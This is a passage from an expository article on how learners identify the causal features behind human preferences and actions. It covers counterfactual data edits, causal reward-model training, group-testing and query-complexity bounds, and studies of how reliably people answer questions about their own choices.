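One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original. The training set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size.

One test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing whether the hypothesis is true. Models trained with edits did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that workers often created contradictions by adding words like "not", which would strengthen a spurious correlation already in the data.

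### A cause that nobody edited

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives a more general explanation. If the premise is that two children are eating pizza, a worker can contradict it by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A model trained only on edits to the verb may stop using the number.

In an invented example of how this happens, a review gives one verdict on the film and another on the cast, each +1 or −1, and the verdict on the film counts for more. The editors change only the verdict on the film.

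| Review | Film | Cast | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: gripping film, good cast | +1 | +1 | Positive |
| Edited: tedious film, good cast | −1 | +1 | Negative |
| Original: tedious film, weak cast | −1 | −1 | Negative |
| Edited: gripping film, weak cast | +1 | −1 | Positive |

All four labels are correct, since people can enjoy a gripping film with a weak cast. We can fit a score, w₁ × film + w₂ × cast, to labels of +1 and −1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the two originals perfectly, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With the edits included, the only perfect fit is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. For a new review that says only that the cast is good, the model fitted to the originals with the smallest weights gives 0.5, which is positive, and the model fitted to all four reviews gives 0, which is neutral.

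The cast is a real cause, but in these data it can't be distinguished from the word "horror", because neither changes when the label flips. Swapping the mushroom features carries the same risk when someone forgets to mention one that matters. In the review example, if an editor also changes "good cast" to "weak cast" in a review that says nothing else, w₂ rises to 1/3, and the model classifies all six reviews correctly.

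Joshi and He analyse a linear model with unlimited data in which the spurious features are as predictive as the causal ones. They conclude that partial edits do worse than no edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the causal signal. The exact threshold is doubtful. Under the assumptions in the paper's main text, the error works out as (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with edits, where a is the edited features' share of the causal signal, and as 1/6 without edits. These are equal at a = 0.5, so partial edits would still do worse than none, but only when that share is below 50%.

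They also tested this on the inference data from Kaushik and colleagues. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: changed numbers | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Insertions only | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
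| Replaced words only | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases only | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions and also on deletions (69.8, against 65.8 with unedited data), but hurt it on the other four types of edit, most of all negation. Results varied by up to about five points between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training on replaced phrases transferred better to other types of edit, presumably because this broad category overlaps with them. In a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a text, training on replaced words also helped with several types of edit that the model hadn't seen.

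Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on other kinds of text rose. Adding more edits from the same workers didn't have this effect. Beyond about 2,000 examples, training on unedited data worked better, which suggests that the workers kept making the same kinds of change.

Kaushik and colleagues had two people revise each review. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one changed, and for the longest reviews the figure was 16.2%. People evidently saw different ways to reverse the same opinion. But the final dataset keeps only one revision per review, picked at random. Keeping both might have covered more causes without requiring any more revisions.

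In a 2021 follow-up study, summarised by Joshi and He, Kaushik and colleagues showed that adding noise to the edited words lowers a model's performance more than adding noise elsewhere. This supports the claim that workers edit real causes. Joshi and He accept that claim but object that workers leave other causes unedited. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement of minimal change and used a language model to write looser, more varied revisions. For sentiment, these outperformed the human edits in some settings.

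### Pairs for a reward model

A language model can also write the edits used to train a reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. The method starts from about 60,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites the answers, changing one attribute at a time.

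**The edit changes a quality that matters.** Gemini improves one attribute of the rejected answer or degrades one attribute of the preferred answer. The better version gets the label "preferred", and training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If an answer correctly explains why greenhouse gases warm the planet, the degraded version might claim that they make the sky brighter.

**Only something irrelevant changes.** These pairs get the label "tie". With Δ for the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

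−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The full formula in the paper has one minus sign too many, which would reward large differences.)

Srivastava and colleagues create ties mainly by attaching two existing, unedited answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are then useless, so neither deserves a higher reward for its length or layout. They also tried paraphrasing an answer, which changes its style and perhaps its length but can accidentally change its content. In a third version, they rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style.

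That avoids faulty rewrites, but it does not necessarily teach a reward model to ignore style. The model could learn to give every off-topic answer the same low score and still favour the longer of two relevant answers. The label can also be wrong, since an abusive off-topic answer is worse than a polite one.

Incomplete edits do less harm when a reward model compares an answer with its own edited version. In the film example, the cast appeared equally often with both labels, which pushed its weight to zero. In a reward model that sums separate attributes, an attribute the edit leaves unchanged cancels out, so the pair provides no evidence about it. Ties are riskier, because if a rewrite matches two answers on the five listed attributes but they still differ in a sixth that people care about, the tie trains the model to ignore that sixth attribute.

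### Benchmark results

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. reWordBench alters those pairs in ways that should preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases, extra spaces or irrelevant code. A pairwise reward model reads both answers together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each separately. These are the accuracies for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

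| Reward model | RewardBench, average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.22 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 59.97 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 64.68 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 72.71 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 79.14 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 61.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.46 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 65.69 |
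| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.46 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 69.81 |

Crome had the highest average with both kinds of model, mostly because of its safety scores. On difficult chat, its Bradley-Terry version did worse than RRM. Its gain on reWordBench is more relevant to spurious features, and Crome was never trained on that benchmark's alterations. The original reWordBench data weren't public, so the researchers rebuilt them from the published instructions.

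Every version with ties did better than the version with only the quality edits. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, but ties between answers with the same content and different styles did best on reWordBench. This is consistent with the concern that ties from unrelated questions don't fully teach a model to ignore style.

Reward models can also choose among several answers from a language model. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.9%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 was instructed to focus on content and largely disregard style, length and politeness, so it judged answers by much the same criteria as Crome. On harmful prompts, 39.4% of Crome's choices among 32 candidates were harmful, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary model. With only two candidates, 32.2% of Crome's choices were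 harmful, so choosing from more candidates led to more harmful answers even with the more robust model.

### Who decided what counts as causal

Gemini generated the five attributes when prompted for what matters in rating an answer to the question. Nobody asked the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent which attributes matter.

Srivastava and colleagues name length and formatting as typical spurious features. But in their worked example, a user asks for a table with two causes of global warming, and Gemini's list of causal attributes includes format, with a weight of 0.15, and conciseness, with 0.1. Including format is reasonable because the user asked for a table. The same feature can therefore be causal for one question and spurious for another, so a fixed list would not work, and the method depends on Gemini's judgement of each question.

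The edits in this example also change more than one attribute. To make the rejected answer more accurate, Gemini added an explanation of how the gases trap heat, which also made the answer longer and more complete. The edit still passed an automatic check for unintended changes. Many such edits would teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. The ties are meant to counteract this, but the paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that editing a causal attribute leaves every spurious one unchanged.

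The choice of language model for editing the texts made a considerable difference. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, the pairwise model's lead over RRM fell by more than half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues still take the remaining lead as a sign that the strength of Crome lies in its causal method.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, build on the same idea but use edited texts only for testing. They collect four answers to each prompt from different sources and train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from any one of them. The answers differ in style, so what they share should mostly be the prompt's intent. A large reconstruction error suggests that an answer has drifted from the question, and the reward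 model's training uses this error. In the test on edited texts, the decoder favoured an original answer over a restyled version 87.7% of the time, though it was near chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Adding the decoder's signal raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83% for a model based on Gemma-2-9B. The training data differed from Crome's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

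In this method, the designers decide that the causal feature is how well an answer matches what the prompt asks for. This works badly when the right answer is a refusal, because a refusal looks off-topic next to an answer that complies with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off for any pair in which the preferred answer looks much more off-topic than the rejected one.

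## How many questions are needed

Kaushik and colleagues paid for thousands of edited texts, whereas the owner of the glass mug answered one question about its material. The minimum number of questions depends on how many explanations the learner has to tell apart.

With n candidate features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A yes-or-no answer divides the remaining sets into two groups, and in the worst case it leaves the larger one. Each question therefore halves the number of sets at best, so it takes at least n questions to guarantee that only one set is left. Asking whether each feature is a cause achieves this minimum, which is 30 questions for 30 features.

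A learner may need far fewer questions if only a few features matter. There are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 ways to pick three features out of 30. Eleven yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 sets and twelve distinguish 4,096, so the minimum in the worst case is 12 questions. A learner that checks the features one at a time may need 29, or 30 if it doesn't know that exactly three matter. If it stops at the third "yes", it needs about 23 on average.

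*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) also gives the bound for a learner that accepts some risk of error. If all the sets are equally likely, the probability of identifying the right one from T answers is at most 2ᵀ divided by the number of sets. After ten answers, the probability is at most 1,024 / 4,060, or about 25%.

Adding irrelevant features to the list raises the minimum number of questions only slightly. With 60 features instead of 30, there are 34,220 possible sets of three, and the minimum rises from 12 to 16. If a language model correctly shortlists ten features, 120 sets remain and the minimum is seven. But no number of questions about the shortlist will reveal a feature missing from it, such as the parent's Lego.

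The minimum is a number of bits rather than a number of questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that asking a person to make thousands of comparisons, each giving at most one bit, is often impractical. Other kinds of answer can carry more, and someone who names the three features that matter gives all 12 bits in one sentence.

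### Asking about several features at once

Twelve yes-or-no questions would be enough only if each one split the possible sets almost evenly. An example is "Is the right set among these 2,030?", which nobody could answer. A more natural question is "Does anything in this group of features matter?"

The mathematics of such questions comes from medicine. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed testing US conscripts for syphilis by mixing blood samples from several men. A negative result would clear the whole group, and a positive one would mean that at least one man was infected.

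Suppose features 4, 17 and 22 out of 30 matter. The learner asks whether any of features 1–15 matter and gets a "yes". It then asks the same about features 1–8 ("yes"), 1–4 ("yes"), 1–2 ("no") and 3 ("no"), which leaves feature 4 as one that matters. It takes feature 4 off the list and starts again with the other 29. According to *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013), this procedure finds the k features that matter among n in at most k⌈log₂ n⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. In this example, the maximum is 3 × 5 = 15. If the number of features that matter is unknown, the learner also has to ask before each round, and once at the end, whether anything on the list still matters. These four extra questions raise the maximum to 19.

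When there are several causes, it can be better to start by asking about fewer than half the features. With three causes among 30 features, a question about 15 of them gets a "yes" 89% of the time, so the answer provides only about half a bit of information. A question about six features gets a "yes" about half the time, so the answer provides nearly one bit. The improved method that Aldridge and colleagues describe therefore starts by splitting the n features into k groups of n/k, where k is the number of causes. It needs about k log₂(n/k) questions plus a few for each cause, and the saving over starting with half the list grows with the number of causes.

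Group questions lose their advantage when many features matter, because nearly every group then contains a cause. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no procedure of this kind is guaranteed to beat individual questions if at least 36.9% of the features matter (12 or more out of 30). Group questions would have had no advantage in Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, where most of the eight features probably mattered.

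Knowing which features belong together can reduce the number of questions. Suppose the 30 features describe ten objects with three attributes each, and the person cares about only one object. Each object has seven non-empty sets of attributes that could be relevant, so there are 70 possible sets. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) gives a bound of ⌈log₂ 70⌉ = 7 questions for this case.

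The number of questions also depends on whether the learner can see each answer before choosing the next question. If all the questions must be fixed in advance and the result must be certain, the number grows roughly with the square of the number of causes instead of in proportion to it. Most of this increase disappears if a small risk of error is acceptable. Aldridge and colleagues show that randomly composed groups, fixed in advance, are then asymptotically as efficient as adaptive questions, as long as the number of causes grows more slowly than about n⁰·⁴.

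These results give the number of questions needed but don't measure the effort of answering them. To correctly answer "no" to a question about 15 features, a person has to consider all 15, and a mistaken "no" dismisses all of them. None of the user studies described so far used group questions, so they don't show how well people would answer such questions.

### Halving the difference between two states

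A learner can run a similar search with questions about actions, so the expert doesn't have to know what influenced those actions. The search starts from two recorded states in which the expert acted differently. At least one feature that differs between the states must have affected the action.

In this example, a driver braked in one recorded state and kept going in another. The states differ in eight features, including a pedestrian, the brake light, rain and darkness. The learner builds new states by combining features from both.

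| State | Features taken from the braking state | Driver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | All eight | Brake |
| Recorded | None | Keep going |
| Question 1 | Pedestrian, brake light, rain, darkness | Brake |
| Question 2 | Brake light, rain | Keep going |
| Question 3 | Brake light, rain, darkness | Keep going |

The states in questions 1 and 3 differ only in the pedestrian, but the driver's answers differ, so the pedestrian is a causal feature. Each question halves the number of differences between a state where the driver brakes and one where the driver doesn't. If the original states differ in d features, the search takes about log₂ d questions, or five for d = 30. Bshouty and Costa call this a folklore result and prove it in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017).

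The search finds only one cause. To find another, the learner needs two states that have the same values for every cause found so far but lead to different actions. For example, if the driver also brakes for red traffic lights, the learner could start the next search from two states without a pedestrian, one with a red light and one with a green light.

The same method works for comparisons. Suppose a person prefers mushroom A to mushroom B, and the two differ in six features. Swapping all six turns A into B and B into A, which reverses the choice. Three comparisons between no swaps and six are enough to find a feature whose swap reverses the choice when added to the earlier swaps. That feature matters, but it need not be the most important one, because the others may nearly balance out.

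All of this assumes that someone can set each feature separately, which a learner can't do just by running its own policies. Some combinations of features also make no sense, such as a wet road surface in a scene without a road.

### When no single change makes a difference

Changing one feature at a time from a single starting state can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a robot should slow down only if its cup is full and a person is nearby. The learner starts with an empty cup and nobody nearby, and changes each of 30 features in turn. Filling the cup alone or adding a person alone doesn't change what the robot should do, so the expert gives the same answer all 30 times, and the learner may conclude that none of the features matters.

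Suppose the robot should slow down only when the cup is full and a person is nearby. If both conditions hold at the start, changing one feature at a time reveals both causes, since removing either one changes the answer. Under an OR rule, where either condition is enough, this procedure reveals both causes only if neither is present at the start. If both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer because the other remains.

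The search by halving would also work with the AND rule, but only once the learner has a state where the robot should slow down. If a rule requires k two-valued features to have particular values, only one combination in 2ᵏ satisfies it. For k = 3, a learner that tries random states needs eight attempts on average to find one that satisfies the rule, and 23 to have a 95% chance of finding one. For k = 10, it needs 1,024 on average and about 3,070 for a 95% chance.

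*Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) proves that the number of questions grows at least in proportion to 2ᵏ even if the learner already knows which k features matter. (A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.) The learner still has to find out what the expert does for each combination of those features, because an arbitrary rule can give a different answer for each one.

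Bshouty and Costa combine the two costs. If a learner may choose questions at random and adapt them to earlier answers, it needs at least about

k log n + 2ᵏ

questions, up to a constant factor. The first term is the cost of locating the causes and the second is the cost of learning how they interact. One of their algorithms comes close to this bound, with the second term multiplied by log(1/δ), where δ is the probability of failure. With logarithms to base 2 and n = 30, the terms are about 15 and 8 for three causes, but 49 and 1,024 for ten. If the learner must fix all its questions in advance, the terms effectively multiply, to 2ᵏ log n. For ten causes that is about 5,000.

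Learning may take much more computation without questions. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that the best known algorithms run in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ when they can ask questions, but in time that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k when they have only randomly drawn examples.

The same survey notes an exception. If changing a feature in a given direction can only push the answer one way, random examples are enough to reach the faster running time, because each cause then correlates with the answer by itself. Many preferences probably have this form. For example, someone who wants a cup kept away from a laptop will rarely want it closer because the light is on.

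Demonstrations also reduce the number of questions needed, because an expert doing the task tends to visit the states that matter. A recording of ordinary driving contains both braking and non-braking, so the learner doesn't have to find the right combination by chance. The exponential number of questions is needed for rules that the demonstrations never triggered, such as slowing down for a full cup when every recorded cup was empty.

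### Repeating questions to people who make mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that every answer is correct. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, participants correctly protected a relevant feature 79% of the time. The calculations below use 79% only as an illustration, because it comes from one kind of question in one study. They also assume that errors are independent.

If the learner asks each of 12 questions once, the chance that all the answers are right is 0.79¹², or about 6%. It could ask each question seven times and go with the majority, which is right if at least four of the seven answers are:

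Σⱼ₌₄⁷ C(7, j) × 0.79ʲ × 0.21⁷⁻ʲ ≈ 0.96,

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are right. This takes 84 answers, but there are still 12 chances for the majority to be wrong, so all 12 results are right only 62% of the time. Raising this to about 95% requires 17 repetitions of each question, or 204 answers.

Asking every question a fixed number of times wastes answers on questions that are already settled. If the learner instead repeats each question until one answer leads by four, it asks each question just under seven times on average, and the leading answer is right 99.5% of the time. For 12 questions, this takes an average of 82 answers, and all 12 results are right about 94% of the time.

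Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives a limit for any such scheme. An answer that is right with probability p carries at most

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is called the channel capacity. For p = 0.79, this is about 0.26 bits. Twelve bits therefore require roughly 12 / 0.26 ≈ 46 answers if the learner is to be right nearly every time. To get near this limit, it would have to combine evidence across different questions instead of settling each one separately.

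The limit falls to about 23 answers if they are 90% reliable and rises to about 182 if they are 65% reliable. Choosing questions by information gain takes reliability into account, but only if the learner's model of human error is roughly right.

Asking the same question repeatedly corrects only independent errors. A user who misunderstands the question will probably give the same wrong answer each time, which will make the learner more confident in that answer.

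### Causal graphs, surprises and disagreeing predictors

Researchers in causal discovery count experiments instead of questions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, consider how to find every causal relation among N variables, assuming no hidden variables, feedback cycles or sample selection bias. In the worst case, this takes log₂ N + 1 experiments if each can randomise any number of variables at once, and N − 1 if each randomises only one.

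With 32 variables, that is 6 experiments instead of 31. If the experimenter can randomise at most four variables at a time, their formula gives 15. An experiment here means enough trials to reveal which variables depend on each other, so 6 experiments could easily require hundreds of expert answers.

Finding only the causes of an action is easier than learning the whole causal graph. The learner can ignore relations between pairs of features, such as whether rain causes darkness or the other way round, and these make up most of a causal graph. The expert's action also can't influence the state it responds to. If an experimenter could set all the features independently at random, a single experiment with enough trials would therefore suffice, because any remaining connection between the features and the action must run from the features to the action.

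*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) bounds the number of mistakes an agent makes while acting for a person in one task after another. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what they wanted. Part of the reward is unknown but the same in every task, so what the agent learns from one surprise helps it in later tasks. The bound grows polynomially with the number of features rather than exponentially. This is possible because the reward is a weighted sum, so no feature's effect depends on its combination with others. However, the agent gets each demonstration only after failing a task, which may be acceptable when the failure is putting a mug in the wrong place but not when it is failing to detect a pedestrian.

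*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several predictors that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled examples, so it doesn't need a list of features. A few labels on those examples then show which predictor to keep. If all the training pictures of large cubes are red, one predictor might learn size and another colour, and the label of a large blue cube would distinguish between them.

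With reliable labels, choosing among K predictors takes at least log₂ K yes-or-no answers, so two predictors need one and eight need three. This is far fewer than 2ⁿ because training has already narrowed the possibilities to a handful. The approach uses the same logic as the expert queries of de Haan and colleagues, but it doesn't need inputs that separate one feature from another. However, it doesn't guarantee that any of the K predictors relies on the right features. The unlabelled examples also have to include large blue cubes or small red ones, or the predictors won't disagree in relevant ways.

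### What the experiments asked of people

The number of answers used in the experiments ranges from a handful to tens of thousands, and what counts as one question also varies widely.

| Experiment | Budget | What one question involves |
|---|---|---|
| de Haan and colleagues, MountainCar | 20 expert queries | Giving the right action for one state |
| DAgger, MountainCar and Hopper | Hundreds and tens of thousands of expert queries | The same |
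| *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* | One relevance question per proposed feature, and one demonstration | Watching a failure and its counterfactual, then judging whether the change should matter |
| *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* | 5 questions per reward | Comparing two mushrooms and, in some conditions, their individual features |
| *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | 20 questions | Watching two drives, choosing one and naming the feature most responsible |
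| *CIVIL*, user study | About 9 demonstrations in five minutes | Performing the task while describing what matters |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | 10 comparisons per task | Choosing between two paths |

Programs answered the questions in the first two rows. If a person needed five seconds per answer, 20 questions would take under two minutes and 20,000 would take about 28 hours.

MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight possible sets of causes, which take at least three yes-or-no answers to tell apart. The 20 queries in the table exceed this minimum partly because the learner picks all its states at once. Hopper has 14 inputs, so identifying the causes takes at most 14 bits. DAgger uses tens of thousands of queries on Hopper, but it also learns its actions from them, so that count doesn't measure how hard the causes are to find.

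The ten comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions* look surprisingly few for a different reason. The robot had to learn how much each of four features matters, not just which ones matter. If each weight could take 20 values, there would be 160,000 combinations, and the counting bound would require at least 18 comparisons. Ten were still useful because the robot started from demonstrations and the researchers told it which features the demonstrations had neglected.

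Adding weights to the earlier example has a similar effect. Finding which three of 30 features matter takes at least 12 yes-or-no answers. Finding their weights too, with 20 possible values for each, raises the minimum to 25.

### Hundreds of comparisons for one user

A simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, September 2026) shows how quickly the number of questions needed can grow. The paper considers assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which people wear to help them move. The robot has eight adjustable settings, and the learner has to find out how they affect eight outcomes for the wearer and how much the wearer values each combination of outcomes.

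The wearer tries a new setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. Park and Collins compared three ways of choosing the next setting for 30 simulated users, and estimated how many comparisons each needed before the learned reward mispredicted only 10% of new choices.

| How the learner chooses the next setting | Comparisons needed | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
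| By mutual information (the same quantity as information gain) | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Their own method, boundary lookahead, first collects settings for which the wearer's choice is still hard to predict. It then estimates how much trying each possible next setting would reduce uncertainty about the whole collection. This estimate includes what the trial would reveal about the wearer's body and preferences.

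This problem takes more questions than finding three relevant features out of 30, for several reasons. The reward is an arbitrary smooth function of eight continuous outcomes, so the value of one outcome can depend on all the others. A reward model that added up weighted outcomes never reached 10% error. The learner can choose only the settings, not the outcomes the wearer compares, and it can't predict in advance what a setting will do. The simulation also adds noise to the settings, the measurements and the wearer's judgement.

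The most important reason is the difficulty of the test. Rewards in the simulation run from 0 to 1, and Park and Collins gave equal weight to four levels of difficulty, the hardest being pairs whose rewards differ by only 0.02 to 0.04. At a difference of 0.02, the simulated wearers chose the worse option 24% of the time. When the test included only pairs that differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead needed about 50 comparisons instead of 413. The number of questions a learner needs may therefore depend more on how fine a distinction it has to make than on how it chooses the questions.

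Choosing comparisons well still more than halved the number needed, but the advantage of choosing by mutual information shrank as the number of outcomes grew. At the highest number of outcomes tested, this method needed more comparisons than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it selected comparisons from unfamiliar regions where the plausible reward models disagreed only because they had no data.

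Information gain is also harder to calculate for large reward models, because the calculation compares many plausible models and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik reduce this computation by tracking a neural network's uncertainty in a much smaller set of parameters, from which they can quickly draw as many models as they need. In their benchmarks, their method learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as the other methods they tried and ran much faster.

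Park and Collins also varied the list of outcomes the learner could use. Adding irrelevant outcomes made its predictions somewhat worse for the same number of comparisons, while leaving out relevant ones made them much worse. They recommend keeping any outcome that is moderately likely to matter. No human has yet tested the system, and wearers might tire or change their minds long before making 413 comparisons.

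## Whether people answer reliably

People answer some kinds of questions much more reliably than others, so no single figure, such as the 79% accuracy assumed in the arithmetic on repeated questions, describes how reliable they are. A driver may know at once what to do when a pedestrian steps out, but prefer one of two routes today and the other a week later. The same driver may be wrong about why they picked a route, and have no idea why a self-driving car failed to brake. Expert queries rely on people knowing what to do, and comparisons rely on them choosing consistently. Relevance questions and requests for reasons rely on people knowing what drives their own choices. Only the methods that start from a failure need people to work out why a machine went wrong.

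### What people say they would do

Someone who answers an expert query usually isn't in the situation it describes, and such answers can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of research on self-knowledge, give an example from Latané and Darley, who found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress if other bystanders are present. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to new participants and asked how they would behave, the participants agreed that the presence of others would make no difference.

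A learner that relied on these answers would wrongly conclude that bystanders don't affect what people do. But most people would probably prefer a robot that helps regardless of who is watching, so the mistaken prediction may be a better guide than the real behaviour. Combining the two would cause problems, because methods that pool demonstrations with expert queries assume that both come from the same policy. Here the demonstrations would show what people do, while the answers would show what they think they should do.

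People can also be wrong about what they want from a machine. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but prefer one that drives more defensively.

These examples don't show how often experts answer queries incorrectly, and neither do the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, in which programs answered instead of people.

### Answering a robot's questions

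*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three types of question in a study with 18 people. Each person taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, giving two demonstrations of each skill. The robot then asked two scripted questions per skill. For cereal, it performed a movement and asked whether it could pour like that. For salt, it held its hand in an unusual position and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked whether to keep the bottle's starting orientation and whether it could pour from different heights.

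| Type of question | Ranked easiest | Ranked hardest | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? | 10 people | 4 people | 3.3 s |
| Can you show me from here? | 3 people | 7 people | 24.1 s |
| Questions about a feature | 5 people | 7 people | 7.2 s |

The differences in ease were not significant (p = 0.21). Thirteen people ranked the feature questions as the smartest. However, five people, none of them native English speakers, had trouble understanding at least one feature question, and the experimenter had to repeat it. Excluding these cases, feature questions took an average of 4.1 seconds.

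Fifteen of the 18 people answered the feature questions with a plain yes or no, which can hide a condition. Some participants doubted that the robot would understand a longer answer. One person said the height question had no yes-or-no answer because "it depended". Another had approved a way of pouring cereal but explained in the survey that it "would only work for a full box of cereal", a condition the robot would miss if it recorded only the "yes".

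Cakmak and Thomaz didn't score the answers for accuracy, so their study measures how easy the questions were, not how reliable the answers were. They also asked each type of question about only one skill, so the questions about cereal may have been easier because cereal is easier to judge.

In a separate experiment, 12 people learned four tasks from videos and could ask a human teacher anything they liked. On average, 82% of their questions were about features. Of these, 28% asked directly whether a feature mattered, 35% asked whether it had to have a certain value, and 27% asked whether it was allowed to have a certain value. Robots could also ask the last two kinds of question, which are more specific and would let a user say that blue and green are acceptable but red isn't.

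### Making the same choice twice

The pilot study by Basu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how consistently people choose between two similar drives. Its noise estimates implied that people choose correctly 69% of the time, or 94% with feature questions. If errors are independent, a person shown the same pair twice would make the same choice 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 57% of the time without feature questions and 89% with them. These figures are predictions from a fitted model. The researchers checked choices against each person's estimated weights and didn't report repeating a question.

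Some inconsistent choices reflect changes in what a person wants rather than mistakes. A passenger may want a gentle ride when tired and a fast one when late. A learner that treats the difference as noise will average the two preferences and may not suit the passenger on either day. It would do better to treat tiredness as another feature.

Basu and colleagues also estimated how reliably people name the feature most responsible for a choice, with a noise parameter of 3.8. If three features contributed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the difference in reward, people would name them about 59%, 28% and 13% of the time. Even someone whose answers fit the model perfectly would therefore name a feature other than the most important one about 41% of the time in this example.

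Participants in the main study felt that feature questions helped them compare drives, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7. But this rating is a self-report of what influenced their choices, and people can be badly wrong about that.

### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, so they're right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

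In a well-known experiment, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

People can also say that a feature influenced them when it had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an emotional scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's reported emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers could have given their answers without reading the description.

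A third experiment produced something like causal confusion in people. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that these traits had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the traits seem worse.

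Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't measure how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. They also argued that a reanalysis of a related experiment showed that people did have some access to their reasons.

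The article became extremely influential, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no empirical research programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stocking experiment doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy, because sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect. A shopper could correctly report choosing the pair that seemed best without knowing that its position made it seem best.

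### Stated weights and fitted weights

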